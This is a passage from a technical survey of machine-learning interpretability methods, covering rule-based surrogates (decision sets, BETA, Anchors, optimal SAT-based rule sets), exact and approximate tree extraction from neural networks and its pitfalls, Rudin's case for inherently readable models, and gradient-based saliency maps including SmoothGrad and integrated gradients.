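| Few rules | $f_1 = M -$ number of rules |
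| Short rules | $f_2 = LM -$ total number of conditions |
| Little overlap within a class | $f_3 = NM^2 -$ total overlap of rules for the same class |
| Little overlap between classes | $f_4 = NM^2 -$ total overlap of rules for different classes |
| Class coverage | $f_5 =$ number of classes with at least one rule |
| Precision | $f_6 = NM -$ total number of examples that rules match but misclassify |
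| Recall | $f_7 =$ number of examples that at least one rule classifies correctly |

Finding the best subset of rules is NP-hard, but the objective is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. If two rules each classify 100 patients correctly and 80 of those patients are the same, the first rule added contributes 100 to the recall term and the second contributes only 20.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use smooth local search, an algorithm for such problems. It starts with an empty working set of rules. To evaluate a candidate rule, it draws many random rule sets, including each rule from the working set with probability 2/3 and every other candidate with probability 1/3, and compares the average score with and without the candidate. It adds a rule to the working set if the rule raises the average score by more than a small threshold, and removes one that lowers it by enough. When no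 rule qualifies to be added or removed, the algorithm draws its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the working set. The researchers run it with two settings and keep the better answer, whose expected score is at least about 2/5 of the best possible.

This guarantee is weak. It requires every term to be non-negative, so the table contains large constants such as $NM^2$, which count towards the 2/5. With 1,000 patients, 100 combinations of at most five conditions, six classes and equal weights, an empty decision set, which gives everyone the default label, scores 20,100,600. No set can score more than 20,101,606, so the empty set is within 0.01% of the maximum and the guarantee rules out almost no decision sets. Larger weights on recall would make it more meaningful, but experiments are still needed to show that the method works well.

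On the medical records, covering about 150,000 patients and six diseases, the method produced 12 rules with an average of 3.2 conditions. CN2, an older method that does not account for overlap or length, produced 38 rules with an average of 9.8 conditions. The shorter set was somewhat less accurate, with an AUC of 61.2 against 64.8 for CN2 and 63.9 for a random forest (random guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100). When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the two terms that favour brevity, the AUC rose to 63.6 and the rules became twice as long. Without the class-coverage term, the set had no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer.

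### How well people read the rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues showed 47 students from a data mining course either a decision set or a decision list learned from the medical records. The students described in writing which patients the model would assign to a disease. The descriptions were correct in 81% of cases with the set and 17% with the list, and correct descriptions took an average of 113 seconds with the set and 397 with the list. The students also answered true-or-false questions about whether some facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis, and got 97% right with the set and 82% with the list. Students who had the list often forgot that a rule applies only if no earlier rule does.

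The grading probably widened the gap. For the decision list, a correct description of a disease had to mention the earlier rules, because they affect who reaches the later ones. For the decision set, naming all the rules for the disease was enough, although the tie-break and the default label also affect who gets that output. Like the study of extracted trees by Bastani and colleagues, this study tested only how well people could read what they were shown. The rules were themselves the model, so the study gives no evidence about whether a decision set would help anyone understand a neural network.

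Several of the seven terms rest on assumptions about what makes rules hard to read. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested such assumptions in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. They wrote decision sets about the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over any question. Participants predicted the model's output, checked a suggested output, or judged whether changing one feature would make a difference.

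New intermediate concepts, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, slowed readers most, each adding about six seconds to an answer. Each extra line added about one second, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same conditions in more rules did not significantly affect speed. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when the rules defined it once and then used its name. None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed.

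Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry less about overlap and more about length and new concepts. That seems right for reading time. But their experiment varied how often conditions recurred, and the main problem with overlap is that two rules can give different outputs for the same input. Reading both rules quickly doesn't help someone who can't tell which one determines the output.

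### From classifier to explanation

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presents BETA, a method that uses decision sets with two levels of rules as surrogates. An outer condition picks out a group of people, and inner rules describe what the network does within that group. For example, the outer condition might be "smokes and does not exercise", and an inner rule might label anyone in that group with a history of depression as "depressed".

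A rule now has three parts, an outer condition $q_i$, an inner condition $s_i$ and a class $c_i$. BETA measures how badly a set $R$ of such rules matches the network $f$ by

$$\text{disagreement}(R) = \sum_i \#\{x : x \text{ satisfies } q_i \text{ and } s_i, \text{ but } f(x) \neq c_i\}.$$

The sum counts errors rule by rule. An input that satisfies two wrong rules counts twice, and one that satisfies no rule doesn't count at all, so a separate term rewards covering as many inputs as possible. Other terms penalise the number of conditions, overlap between rules, and features that appear in both outer and inner conditions. The number of rules, their width and the number of groups have fixed limits. A local search that deletes and exchanges rules guarantees about 1/5 of the best score, though this objective also contains large constants.

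The two levels let users ask about features they care about. If a doctor wants to know how a model behaves for patients with different smoking and exercise habits, the algorithm builds the outer conditions from those two features alone. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed this approach further as MUSE in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*.

Both papers test the method on a five-layer network that classified about 33,000 people as depressed or healthy. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues report about 85% agreement with the network, using an average of ten conditions per rule, while other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues report about 80% for what appears to be the same comparison. Both figures may overstate how well the rules match the network. If the network called 75% of people healthy, the single rule "everyone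 is healthy" would agree with it 75% of the time.

In a user study, the researchers gave 33 people one of three explanations of the network and asked each person five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman would certainly get the label "healthy". Another 11 people answered using explanations whose outer conditions contained the features in the question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
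|---|---|---|
| Two-level decision set | 94.5% | 160 s |
| Interpretable Decision Set | 89.2% | 231 s |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 s |
| Two-level set with matching features | 98.3% | 78 s |

The differences are large in time but small in accuracy. If the three groups were equal in size, each gave only 55 answers, and the two kinds of decision set differed by about three correct answers. The researchers also chose the matching features themselves, so the last row shows results for a user who has already picked the right ones.

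More importantly, an answer counted as correct if it followed from the explanation, even if the network predicted something else. Someone could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network's prediction for every person the rules classify differently.

### Anchors, rules for a single prediction

One way to get closer to the network is to explain less of it at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that is enough to fix one prediction. For an input $x$ and a model $f$, a rule $A$ that $x$ satisfies is an anchor if

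$$\Pr[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A] \geq 0.95,$$

where $z$ is a random variation of $x$. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". As long as both stay, the model almost always outputs "positive" when similar words replace the others.

The algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most promising candidates at each step. It queries the model most about candidates that are hard to tell apart. Among the rules that pass the threshold, it prefers the one that applies to the largest share of variations. An anchor can expose odd behaviour in the model. For one photograph of a dog, the single word "What" was an anchor for the answer "dog", and the model gave that answer even to a question about the floor.

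Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a model's outputs on new inputs, which is a harder test than reading rules correctly. Students could answer "I don't know". For a network that answered questions about one photograph, students who had seen an anchor made a prediction 32% of the time and were right in 93% of those cases. Those who had seen a linear explanation from LIME made a prediction 72% of the time and were right in 58% of those cases. By these averages, the anchor group got about 30% of all questions right and 2% wrong, while the LIME group got about 41% right and 30% wrong. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when not to guess, but after two explanations of an income model, the LIME group was slightly more precise.

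Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary, where almost any change alters the output. The income model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions and would apply to hardly anyone else. Two anchors with different outputs can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely, but Siala and colleagues found that the method does not prevent it.

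### Exact solvers

The search methods behind BETA and Interpretable Decision Sets may miss the best set of rules. Since 2020, researchers have developed methods that find it and prove that no better one exists. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020) measures size by the total number of conditions, plus one for each rule's class, instead of the number of rules, because three rules with 100 conditions each are harder to read than five rules with 20. Its method writes a logical formula that can be satisfied only if a decision set of size 1 classifies every training example correctly, then passes the formula to a general-purpose solver. If no such set exists, it tries size 2, and so on.

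Requiring perfect accuracy makes the problem very hard. One version of the method that does so finished only 196 of 1,065 training sets within 30 minutes each. A version that accepts some errors in exchange for a smaller set finished 1,024. Its decision sets had an average size of 4.2, against 35.1 for RIPPER, a fast greedy method. The average is low partly because the solver returned a set of size 1 for more than 400 training sets, and such a set has no conditions and gives every input the same class. RIPPER was more accurate, averaging 68.1% against 60.9% when unfinished cases count as zero.

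Solvers have become much faster since then. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) lists the possible rules first and then picks the smallest group that covers the data. For perfectly accurate sets, this is a few orders of magnitude faster than earlier logic-based methods. It leaves overlapping rules to future work. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) selects the best 20 rules from a large collection of trees, typically within seconds or minutes, where two commercial solvers failed to finish in three hours. *MOSS* (Liu, 2025) aims for stability as well as accuracy and a small number of rules, and lets users see how much accuracy they would lose for more stability.

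The number of possible rules still grows exponentially with the number of features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes column generation, which avoids listing them all. The solver starts with a few rules and creates new ones only when they would improve the solution. Even so, exact methods are best suited to tables with a modest number of meaningful columns.

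Better search may not improve the rules by much. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) notes that greedy methods are often optimal or close to it when researchers can compute the optimum. For someone explaining a network, a proof that the rules are optimal may be more useful than the improvement. If a greedy method finds 20 rules that match the network on 85% of inputs, a better search might still find 20 that match it on more. If a solver proves that no 20 rules can do better on those inputs, the network's behaviour on them is too complicated for 20 rules of that kind, and the user has to accept a longer or less accurate explanation.

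## How trees and rules misdescribe the network they imitate

Low fidelity is easy to detect by counting how often a surrogate's outputs differ from the network's. But a tree or a set of rules can match every output and still rely on features the network doesn't use, and a fidelity score can't detect that mistake.

### Substitute features

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with a model $B$ that has two inputs. In their data, $x_1$ follows a standard bell curve and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The model reads only $x_2$, while its surrogate $E$ reads only $x_1$:

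$$B(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_2 \geq 0], \qquad E(x_1, x_2) = \mathbf{1}[x_1 \geq 0].$$

The surrogate's output differs from the model's only when one input is negative and the other is not. If $x_1 = x_2$ for every input, the outputs always match and the surrogate has 100% fidelity. Yet the surrogate uses $x_1$, which the model ignores, and leaves out $x_2$, the only feature the model uses. If the law forbids decisions based on $x_2$, anyone who relies on the surrogate to check the model will miss the violation.

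Real features rarely match so perfectly. If the two inputs are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the rules disagree on a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of inputs. A correlation of 0.95 gives a fidelity of about 90%, and 0.99 gives about 95.5%. Several features together may also approximate a prohibited one better than any single feature does.

A second theorem covers this more general situation. Call an explanation acceptable if it leaves out the prohibited features and includes the ones people want to see. Suppose the best explanation of any kind disagrees with the model on a share $d$ of inputs. Suppose also that the best acceptable model disagrees with the original on a share $\epsilon_R$, and that restricting explanations of this second model to acceptable ones adds $\epsilon_A$ to their disagreement with it. Then some acceptable explanation disagrees with the original model on at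 most

$$d + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A$$

of inputs. With values of 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the limit is 5.5%. The proof uses the fact that if two models give different outputs for an input, any third model must differ from at least one of them there.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, and asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court. The researchers built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. They produced three explanations of it with a modified version of MUSE. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether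 they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

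Only about ten students saw each version, so 9.1% probably means one person in eleven. The difference between 9.1% and 88% is still too large to attribute to chance. The difference between 70% and 88% could come from one or two people, so the study gives little evidence that mentioning the wanted features increased trust any further. The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

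The model in this study was a readable set of rules, not a neural network, so the researchers could show it to some of the students. It is unclear why explanations without race and gender matched the model so well. Other features may have served as proxies for them, as in the theorem, or the two features may have changed few of the model's outputs. Either way, most students who saw only those explanations approved the model, while nearly everyone who saw its rules rejected it.

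As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model interactively. Six other students could ask MUSE for explanations organised by features they chose, such as race, and only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish that this works. An explanation organised by race also shows only that outputs differ between racial groups, which would be true even of a model that used only age and criminal record. A more direct check is to change only the race field in a record and run the model again. In the two-variable example, changing $x_2$ from 1 to −1 while $x_1$ stays at 1 flips the model's output but not the surrogate's.

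### Trees that copy a network exactly

For many networks, there is a tree that gives the same output on every input, including inputs like $(1, -1)$ that never occur in the data. Such a tree cannot replace a feature the network uses with one that only matches it on the data. The tree is simplest to construct for ReLU networks. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). Once the on and off units are known, the rest of the calculation is linear, so a tree can test each unit in turn and then apply the matching linear function.

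Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, give a small example of a tree that always matches the network but is larger than necessary. A single hidden unit computes $h = \max(0, x)$, and the logits of the three classes are 0.001, 0 and $h$. The tree first tests whether $x$ is above 0. If it isn't, $h$ is 0 and the network outputs the first class. If it is, $h$ equals $x$, and the tree tests whether $x$ is above 0.001 to decide between the first class and the third. The second test alone would give the same outputs.

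Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, describes the construction for networks with many layers. Leaving out the constants, the sums that the second layer computes for an input $x$ are

$$W_2 D W_1 x,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the weights of the two layers and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Every question in the tree therefore concerns a weighted sum of the original inputs, and in later layers the weights depend on the earlier answers. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove the equivalence formally, with a linear formula at each leaf. Aytekin also extends it to smooth activation functions, but there even one hidden unit needs infinitely many branches.

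An exact tree can be very informative for a tiny network. Aytekin trained one with four hidden units to compute $x^2$ for numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. The full tree had 16 leaves, but many of its paths were impossible, such as one that required $x$ to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Removing them left five leaves:

| Range of $x$ | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
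| −1.16 to 0.11 | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| 0.32 to 1 | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| Above 1 | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

Aytekin points out that the ranges are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned that $x$ and $-x$ have the same square. The two outer formulas also continue in straight lines, so the network becomes less and less accurate for large numbers. The table also shows that the network outputs about −0.23 at $x = 0.11$, although no square is negative.

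Reading a network this way soon becomes impossible as the network grows, because the full tree for $d$ hidden units has $2^d$ leaves. A first layer of 64 units gives $2^{64}$ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Many of these may be impossible to reach, but how many depends on the number of input variables. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use the same relationship in the other direction, to store a huge tree compactly in a few units.

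With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. The first line cuts the plane into two regions. In general, a new line crosses all the earlier ones, and if there are $k$ of them it adds $k + 1$ regions. Twenty lines therefore make $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 211$ regions. For $m$ units in one hidden layer and $n$ inputs, the number is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i},$$

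as Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, explain. When 20 units have 20 inputs, the sum is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, because every combination of on and off can occur. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that even counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for all such networks.

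Hanin and Rolnick found that extra layers usually don't multiply the regions further, though they can. They trained networks on MNIST and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. The number of regions was roughly half the square of the number of hidden units, or about 1,800 for 60 units, and training changed it little. The whole space can contain far more regions than a slice. For a network with 60 units and all 784 pixels as inputs, their upper limit is still on the order of $2^{60}$.

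Chang and colleagues avoid building impossible branches. Before each split, their algorithm solves a small linear program to check whether inputs can reach both sides. For a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the tree then grows only polynomially with the width of the network, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. The algorithm converted all the test controllers, which had two and four inputs, in under a minute. Verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks on one task and up to twice as fast on the other. Unlike proofs about VIPER's trees, these proofs also apply to the original networks. This makes an exact tree useful for verification even if nobody can read it.

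### Why readable trees lose fidelity

People can read a tree more easily if it has few questions and each concerns a single feature. Both restrictions reduce fidelity. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a network outputs "high" whenever $x_2 > x_1$. A tree can match the network exactly with one question about a weighted sum, "is $x_2 - x_1$ above 0?". A tree with single-feature questions has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. If it cuts the input square into $n$ equal columns and asks one question about $x_2$ in each, it disagrees with the network on a fraction $1/(4n)$ of inputs. Reaching 99% fidelity this way takes 25 columns and 49 questions.

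More inputs require many more columns. If the network compares $x_3$ with the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the columns must form a grid, and 99% fidelity takes 289 of them. A reader would struggle to recognise a simple comparison in the resulting hundreds of thresholds. Real networks may have boundaries that suit a tree better, as the small trees from the medical networks suggest. Still, if a short tree has low fidelity, a reader can't tell whether the network is complicated or just uses sums.

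Pixels are particularly unsuitable for single-feature questions. Moving a handwritten 7 two pixels to the right changes the brightness of many pixels without changing the digit, so the answer to a question about one pixel means little by itself. Neighbouring pixels also usually have similar brightness, so a tree's choice between them is close to arbitrary. A path with ten questions would test ten of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image and would not describe any shapes.

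The exact tree doesn't solve this problem, because each of its questions can give a different weight to every pixel. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, the first questions each involve only a small patch, but there are many such questions. If the first layer applies 64 filters to every 3-by-3 patch of an MNIST image, each path through the tree has 43,264 questions about that layer before pruning.

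Hand-designed features make a tree shorter and easier to read, and they greatly raised fidelity in Farooq and Iqbal's drone study. But the networks never received those features, only raw numbers from which a person could calculate them. The tree's questions therefore describe when the network acts, without showing that it calculates anything like "distance to the nearest target".

### Queries on inputs that never occur

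TREPAN and its successors rely on made-up inputs, some of which are unrealistic. Suppose half of all patients are women and 4% are pregnant. If a program draws sex and pregnancy independently, 2% of the generated patients will be pregnant women and 2% will be pregnant men. The network will label the pregnant men, though nothing in its training determined what those labels should be. When the program evaluates a question about pregnancy, those labels count as much as the labels of the pregnant women.

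Craven's refinement, which re-estimates the frequencies lower in the tree, helps once the tree has split on sex. Bastani and colleagues' mixture of Gaussians captures only the links between features that show up as differences between clusters. If two measurements are always equal, a mixture with one cluster would model them as unrelated, and a mixture would need many small clusters to follow the line on which the real inputs lie.

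Testing the tree on real data won't expose a branch that exists only because of unrealistic inputs, since no real input reaches it. A reader may then be worried or reassured by a rule for cases that don't occur.

Yet unrealistic queries are the only way to tell perfect substitutes apart. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, sampling only realistic inputs leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ tied. If the program draws them independently, the two rules disagree on half the inputs, and the tree correctly chooses $x_2$. The right sampling method therefore depends on the purpose. An auditor looking for a prohibited feature needs to query some feature combinations that never occur in practice, while someone who wants to predict the network's behaviour in use should avoid them. Many papers report a single fidelity figure without discussing this choice, which makes it hard to know which purpose their trees suit.

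### Trees that change from run to run

Because the generated inputs are random, running an extraction program twice on the same model can produce two different trees. Bastani and colleagues measured this by extracting ten trees from their diabetes model and comparing every pair. A node counted as matching if both trees split on the same feature at the same threshold in that position. The researchers compared their method with born-again trees, which keep few samples for the deeper nodes.

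| Samples per node | Matching nodes, their method | Matching nodes, born-again trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 67% | 25% |

Their trees were much more stable, but a third of the nodes still differed with 20,000 samples per tree. The measure is strict, because a different question near the top can change everything below it, so two trees that divide the patients in nearly the same way can have few matching nodes. The diabetes model was a random forest, so the figures for a neural network could be higher or lower.

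The convergence proof by Bastani and colleagues assumes there are no exact ties between questions, which they consider very unlikely in practice. But correlated features easily produce near-ties, and if two features are almost interchangeable, random variation in the sample can decide which one the tree uses. Taking ten times as many samples reduces the random error in each estimate only by a factor of about three. Greedy construction adds to the instability because the program never reconsiders an early choice. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also name greedy splitting as a source of unstable trees in the local explanations they wanted to improve.

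Two different trees can match the model equally well, so this instability need not affect fidelity, but it matters to anyone who wants to know which features the model uses. If arthritis medication appears in the tree from one run but not the next, neither tree is enough to tell whether the model uses it. Features that appear in nearly every run are more likely to be ones the model uses, though a stable tree can still contain substitutes. For example, if the model uses $x_2$, a program that always chose $x_1$ over $x_2$ would make the same mistake in every run.

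### Losing what made the network accurate

A surrogate can also imitate an accurate network closely and still be much less accurate than the network. *Faithful to What?* tests linear surrogates using $R^2$, the share of variation that a model accounts for. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate's $R^2$ was 0.92 against the network's outputs and 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against the actual costs, and a linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78.

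The network was better than that ordinary linear model because it had learned something no linear formula could express. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce this part, so it can match most of the network's outputs and still leave out what made the network better. The surrogate scored surprisingly far below the ordinary linear model, though. If both were least-squares fits and every score came from the same data, a simple linear correction could raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98. That seems unlikely, so differences in how the models were fitted or tested may explain some of the gap.

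A second experiment, on house prices in California, avoids this difficulty by comparing the same surrogate across income groups. The network was trained on districts in the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network's predictions was about 0.65 both in that group and in the richest tenth. In the middle group, the network's typical error on prices was 0.519, and the surrogate's was 0.199 higher. In the richest tenth, the surrogate's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. A user who monitored only fidelity would have missed that the network was much less accurate on the richest districts, which were unlike those in its training data.

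Trees need not have the same problem. TREPAN's trees, for example, captured some of what their networks had learned that C4.5 had missed. Whether a surrogate keeps the useful part of what a network has learned depends on what its form can express. An easy way to check is to test the surrogate against the true answers as well as the network's outputs.

### Using the readable model instead

Problems like these are one reason Rudin wants people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because a perfect one could replace the original model. If a surrogate agrees with a network on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which these are has no reason to trust either model. Anyone looking for faults also has to check two models instead of one.

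Exact trees are an exception to the claim that explanations must be wrong, because they copy a network perfectly, but they are usually too large to read. The claim holds better for explanations that a person could use. The 10% argument is weaker than it looks, because a user can run both models on the same case and see whether their outputs match. That comparison doesn't show whether they match for the same reason, so the more serious objection is that the explanation may rely on substitute features. A readable model avoids this problem because the rules a person reads are the ones that produce the output. The bail study supports Rudin on this point, since nearly all the students who saw the model's actual rules rejected the model.

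Rudin's other arguments are more practical. COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider themselves, but she suspects that many don't know it is missing. A readable model would make the omission obvious. A score with more than 130 factors also creates many opportunities for data entry errors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team correct the data and abandon false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

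She also has a reason to expect that accurate readable models often exist. Many models may predict almost equally well on the same data, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls these models the Rashomon set. Someone building a readable model can choose any member of the set, whereas a surrogate has to imitate one network, including its mistakes. TREPAN's results on bacterial promoters fit this argument, because its trees matched the true answers more often than they matched the network.

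Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. She accepts that companies would find it harder to profit from readable models, that these models can take more computing and expert time to build, and that an overly broad rule might discourage industry from useful work.

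The main reply is that the Rashomon set for a given problem may not contain a model that people can read. Rudin says she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, but her examples come mainly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where the data often consists of meaningful features. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, accept that language models have no known readable design. Vidal and Ferry consider explanations particularly important where transparency by design is infeasible, but warn that explanations can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation.

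The trees in the wine experiment by Bastani and colleagues distinguished bad networks from good ones, so they must have contained some real information about the networks, even if they did not reproduce the networks' calculations. Some critics go further than Rudin and charge that any correspondence between an explanation and a model's reasoning is chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to this charge, which is too strong for extracted trees.

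An imperfect explanation can also reveal a fault. The diabetes tree led a physician to a dangerous pattern, which the researchers could then check in the data. Rudin herself mentions a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine, and says that even an explanation of the network would have exposed this. But an imperfect explanation can't show that a model is free of faults. If a surrogate mentions race, an auditor can test whether the network really uses it, but the auditor still has to run that test when the surrogate doesn't mention race, because the surrogate may have used another variable in its place.

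## How saliency maps are computed

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a score, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. To compute a map, the user supplies a trained network, an input and a class. Some methods also need a baseline or a choice of layer. The methods differ mainly in what the score measures.

### The gradient and its variants

The simplest score is the gradient of the class's logit $S_c$. Simonyan and colleagues compute it at the image $I_0$ and keep the largest rate among each pixel's colour channels, ignoring the sign:

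$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right| \text{ at } I = I_0,$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column and $k$ is the colour. If the rates for red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel scores 0.7. One backward pass gives all the rates at once. It starts at the logit and works back through the layers to the pixels, multiplying the rates of successive steps and adding up the results over all the routes. The finished map shows which pixels would change the logit fastest if someone altered them slightly.

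That differs from how much each pixel contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments that grow to a total of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ in ten years. The gradient favours the second investment, where another dollar returns ten. But if someone puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000. Multiplying each rate by the value of its input gives these contributions:

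$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input} = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

The scores add up to the output for a linear model without a constant term, but not necessarily for other models. In the earlier toy model $S = x_1 x_2$, at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, each input scores 0.3, so the scores add up to 0.6, while the output is 0.3.

Multiplying by the input also means that black pixels in an image always score 0 if black has the value 0. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a black ball on a white background, which the map could never highlight even though the network recognises it correctly. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, making the map look sharper than the underlying gradient.

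A heatmap also depends on how the scores are converted to colours. Smilkov and colleagues found that ignoring the sign of the gradients gave clearer maps of photographs, because the sign can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. For example, a white ball on a dark background tends to have positive gradients, and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones. However, a map without signs no longer distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the highest 1% of scores, since a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

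Gradient maps of photographs usually look noisy. To find out why, Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and tracked the gradient at one pixel. The network's label stayed correct throughout, but the gradient fluctuated sharply. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_t),$$

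where $M_c$ is the gradient map and each $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further improvement beyond 50 copies. The result shows how sensitive the logit is on average in the neighbourhood of the image.

In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. This is evidence only about how the maps look. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might accurately show what the network uses, in which case smoothing would hide it. SmoothGrad also adds noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the random changes push some pixels outside the valid range, for example to values darker than black, and reports that this noise makes up as much as 12.6% in an experiment.

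### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients have a more basic problem, which a network with one input and one ReLU unit is enough to show:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so both the plain gradient and gradient × input give $x$ a score of 0, even though $x$ is the only input and the output would be 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0. Researchers call this saturation. An image with more than enough evidence for a class can have the same effect on a large network. SmoothGrad hardly helps. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, only about 2.3% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.023.

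Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve the problem by measuring the gradient along the whole way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Their method, integrated gradients, scores feature $i$ by

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average gradient on the straight line between the two points, and the factor in front is the change in the feature between them. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the feature changes by 2, so the score of $x$ is 1, which is the full change in the output.

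The scores always account for the full change, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

This holds because each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each feature's rate times its movement, and these changes add up to the total change in output. For $S = x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of zero for both inputs, the average rates along the line to $(3, 0.1)$ are 0.05 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. Multiplying each rate by its input's movement gives both inputs a score of 0.15, and the scores add up to the output of 0.3.

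Software approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend adding up the scores and comparing the total with the change in output to check that the calculation used enough points, though this doesn't show whether the baseline was a good choice.

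### Choosing a baseline

For the same network and the same input, $x = 2$, the score depends entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
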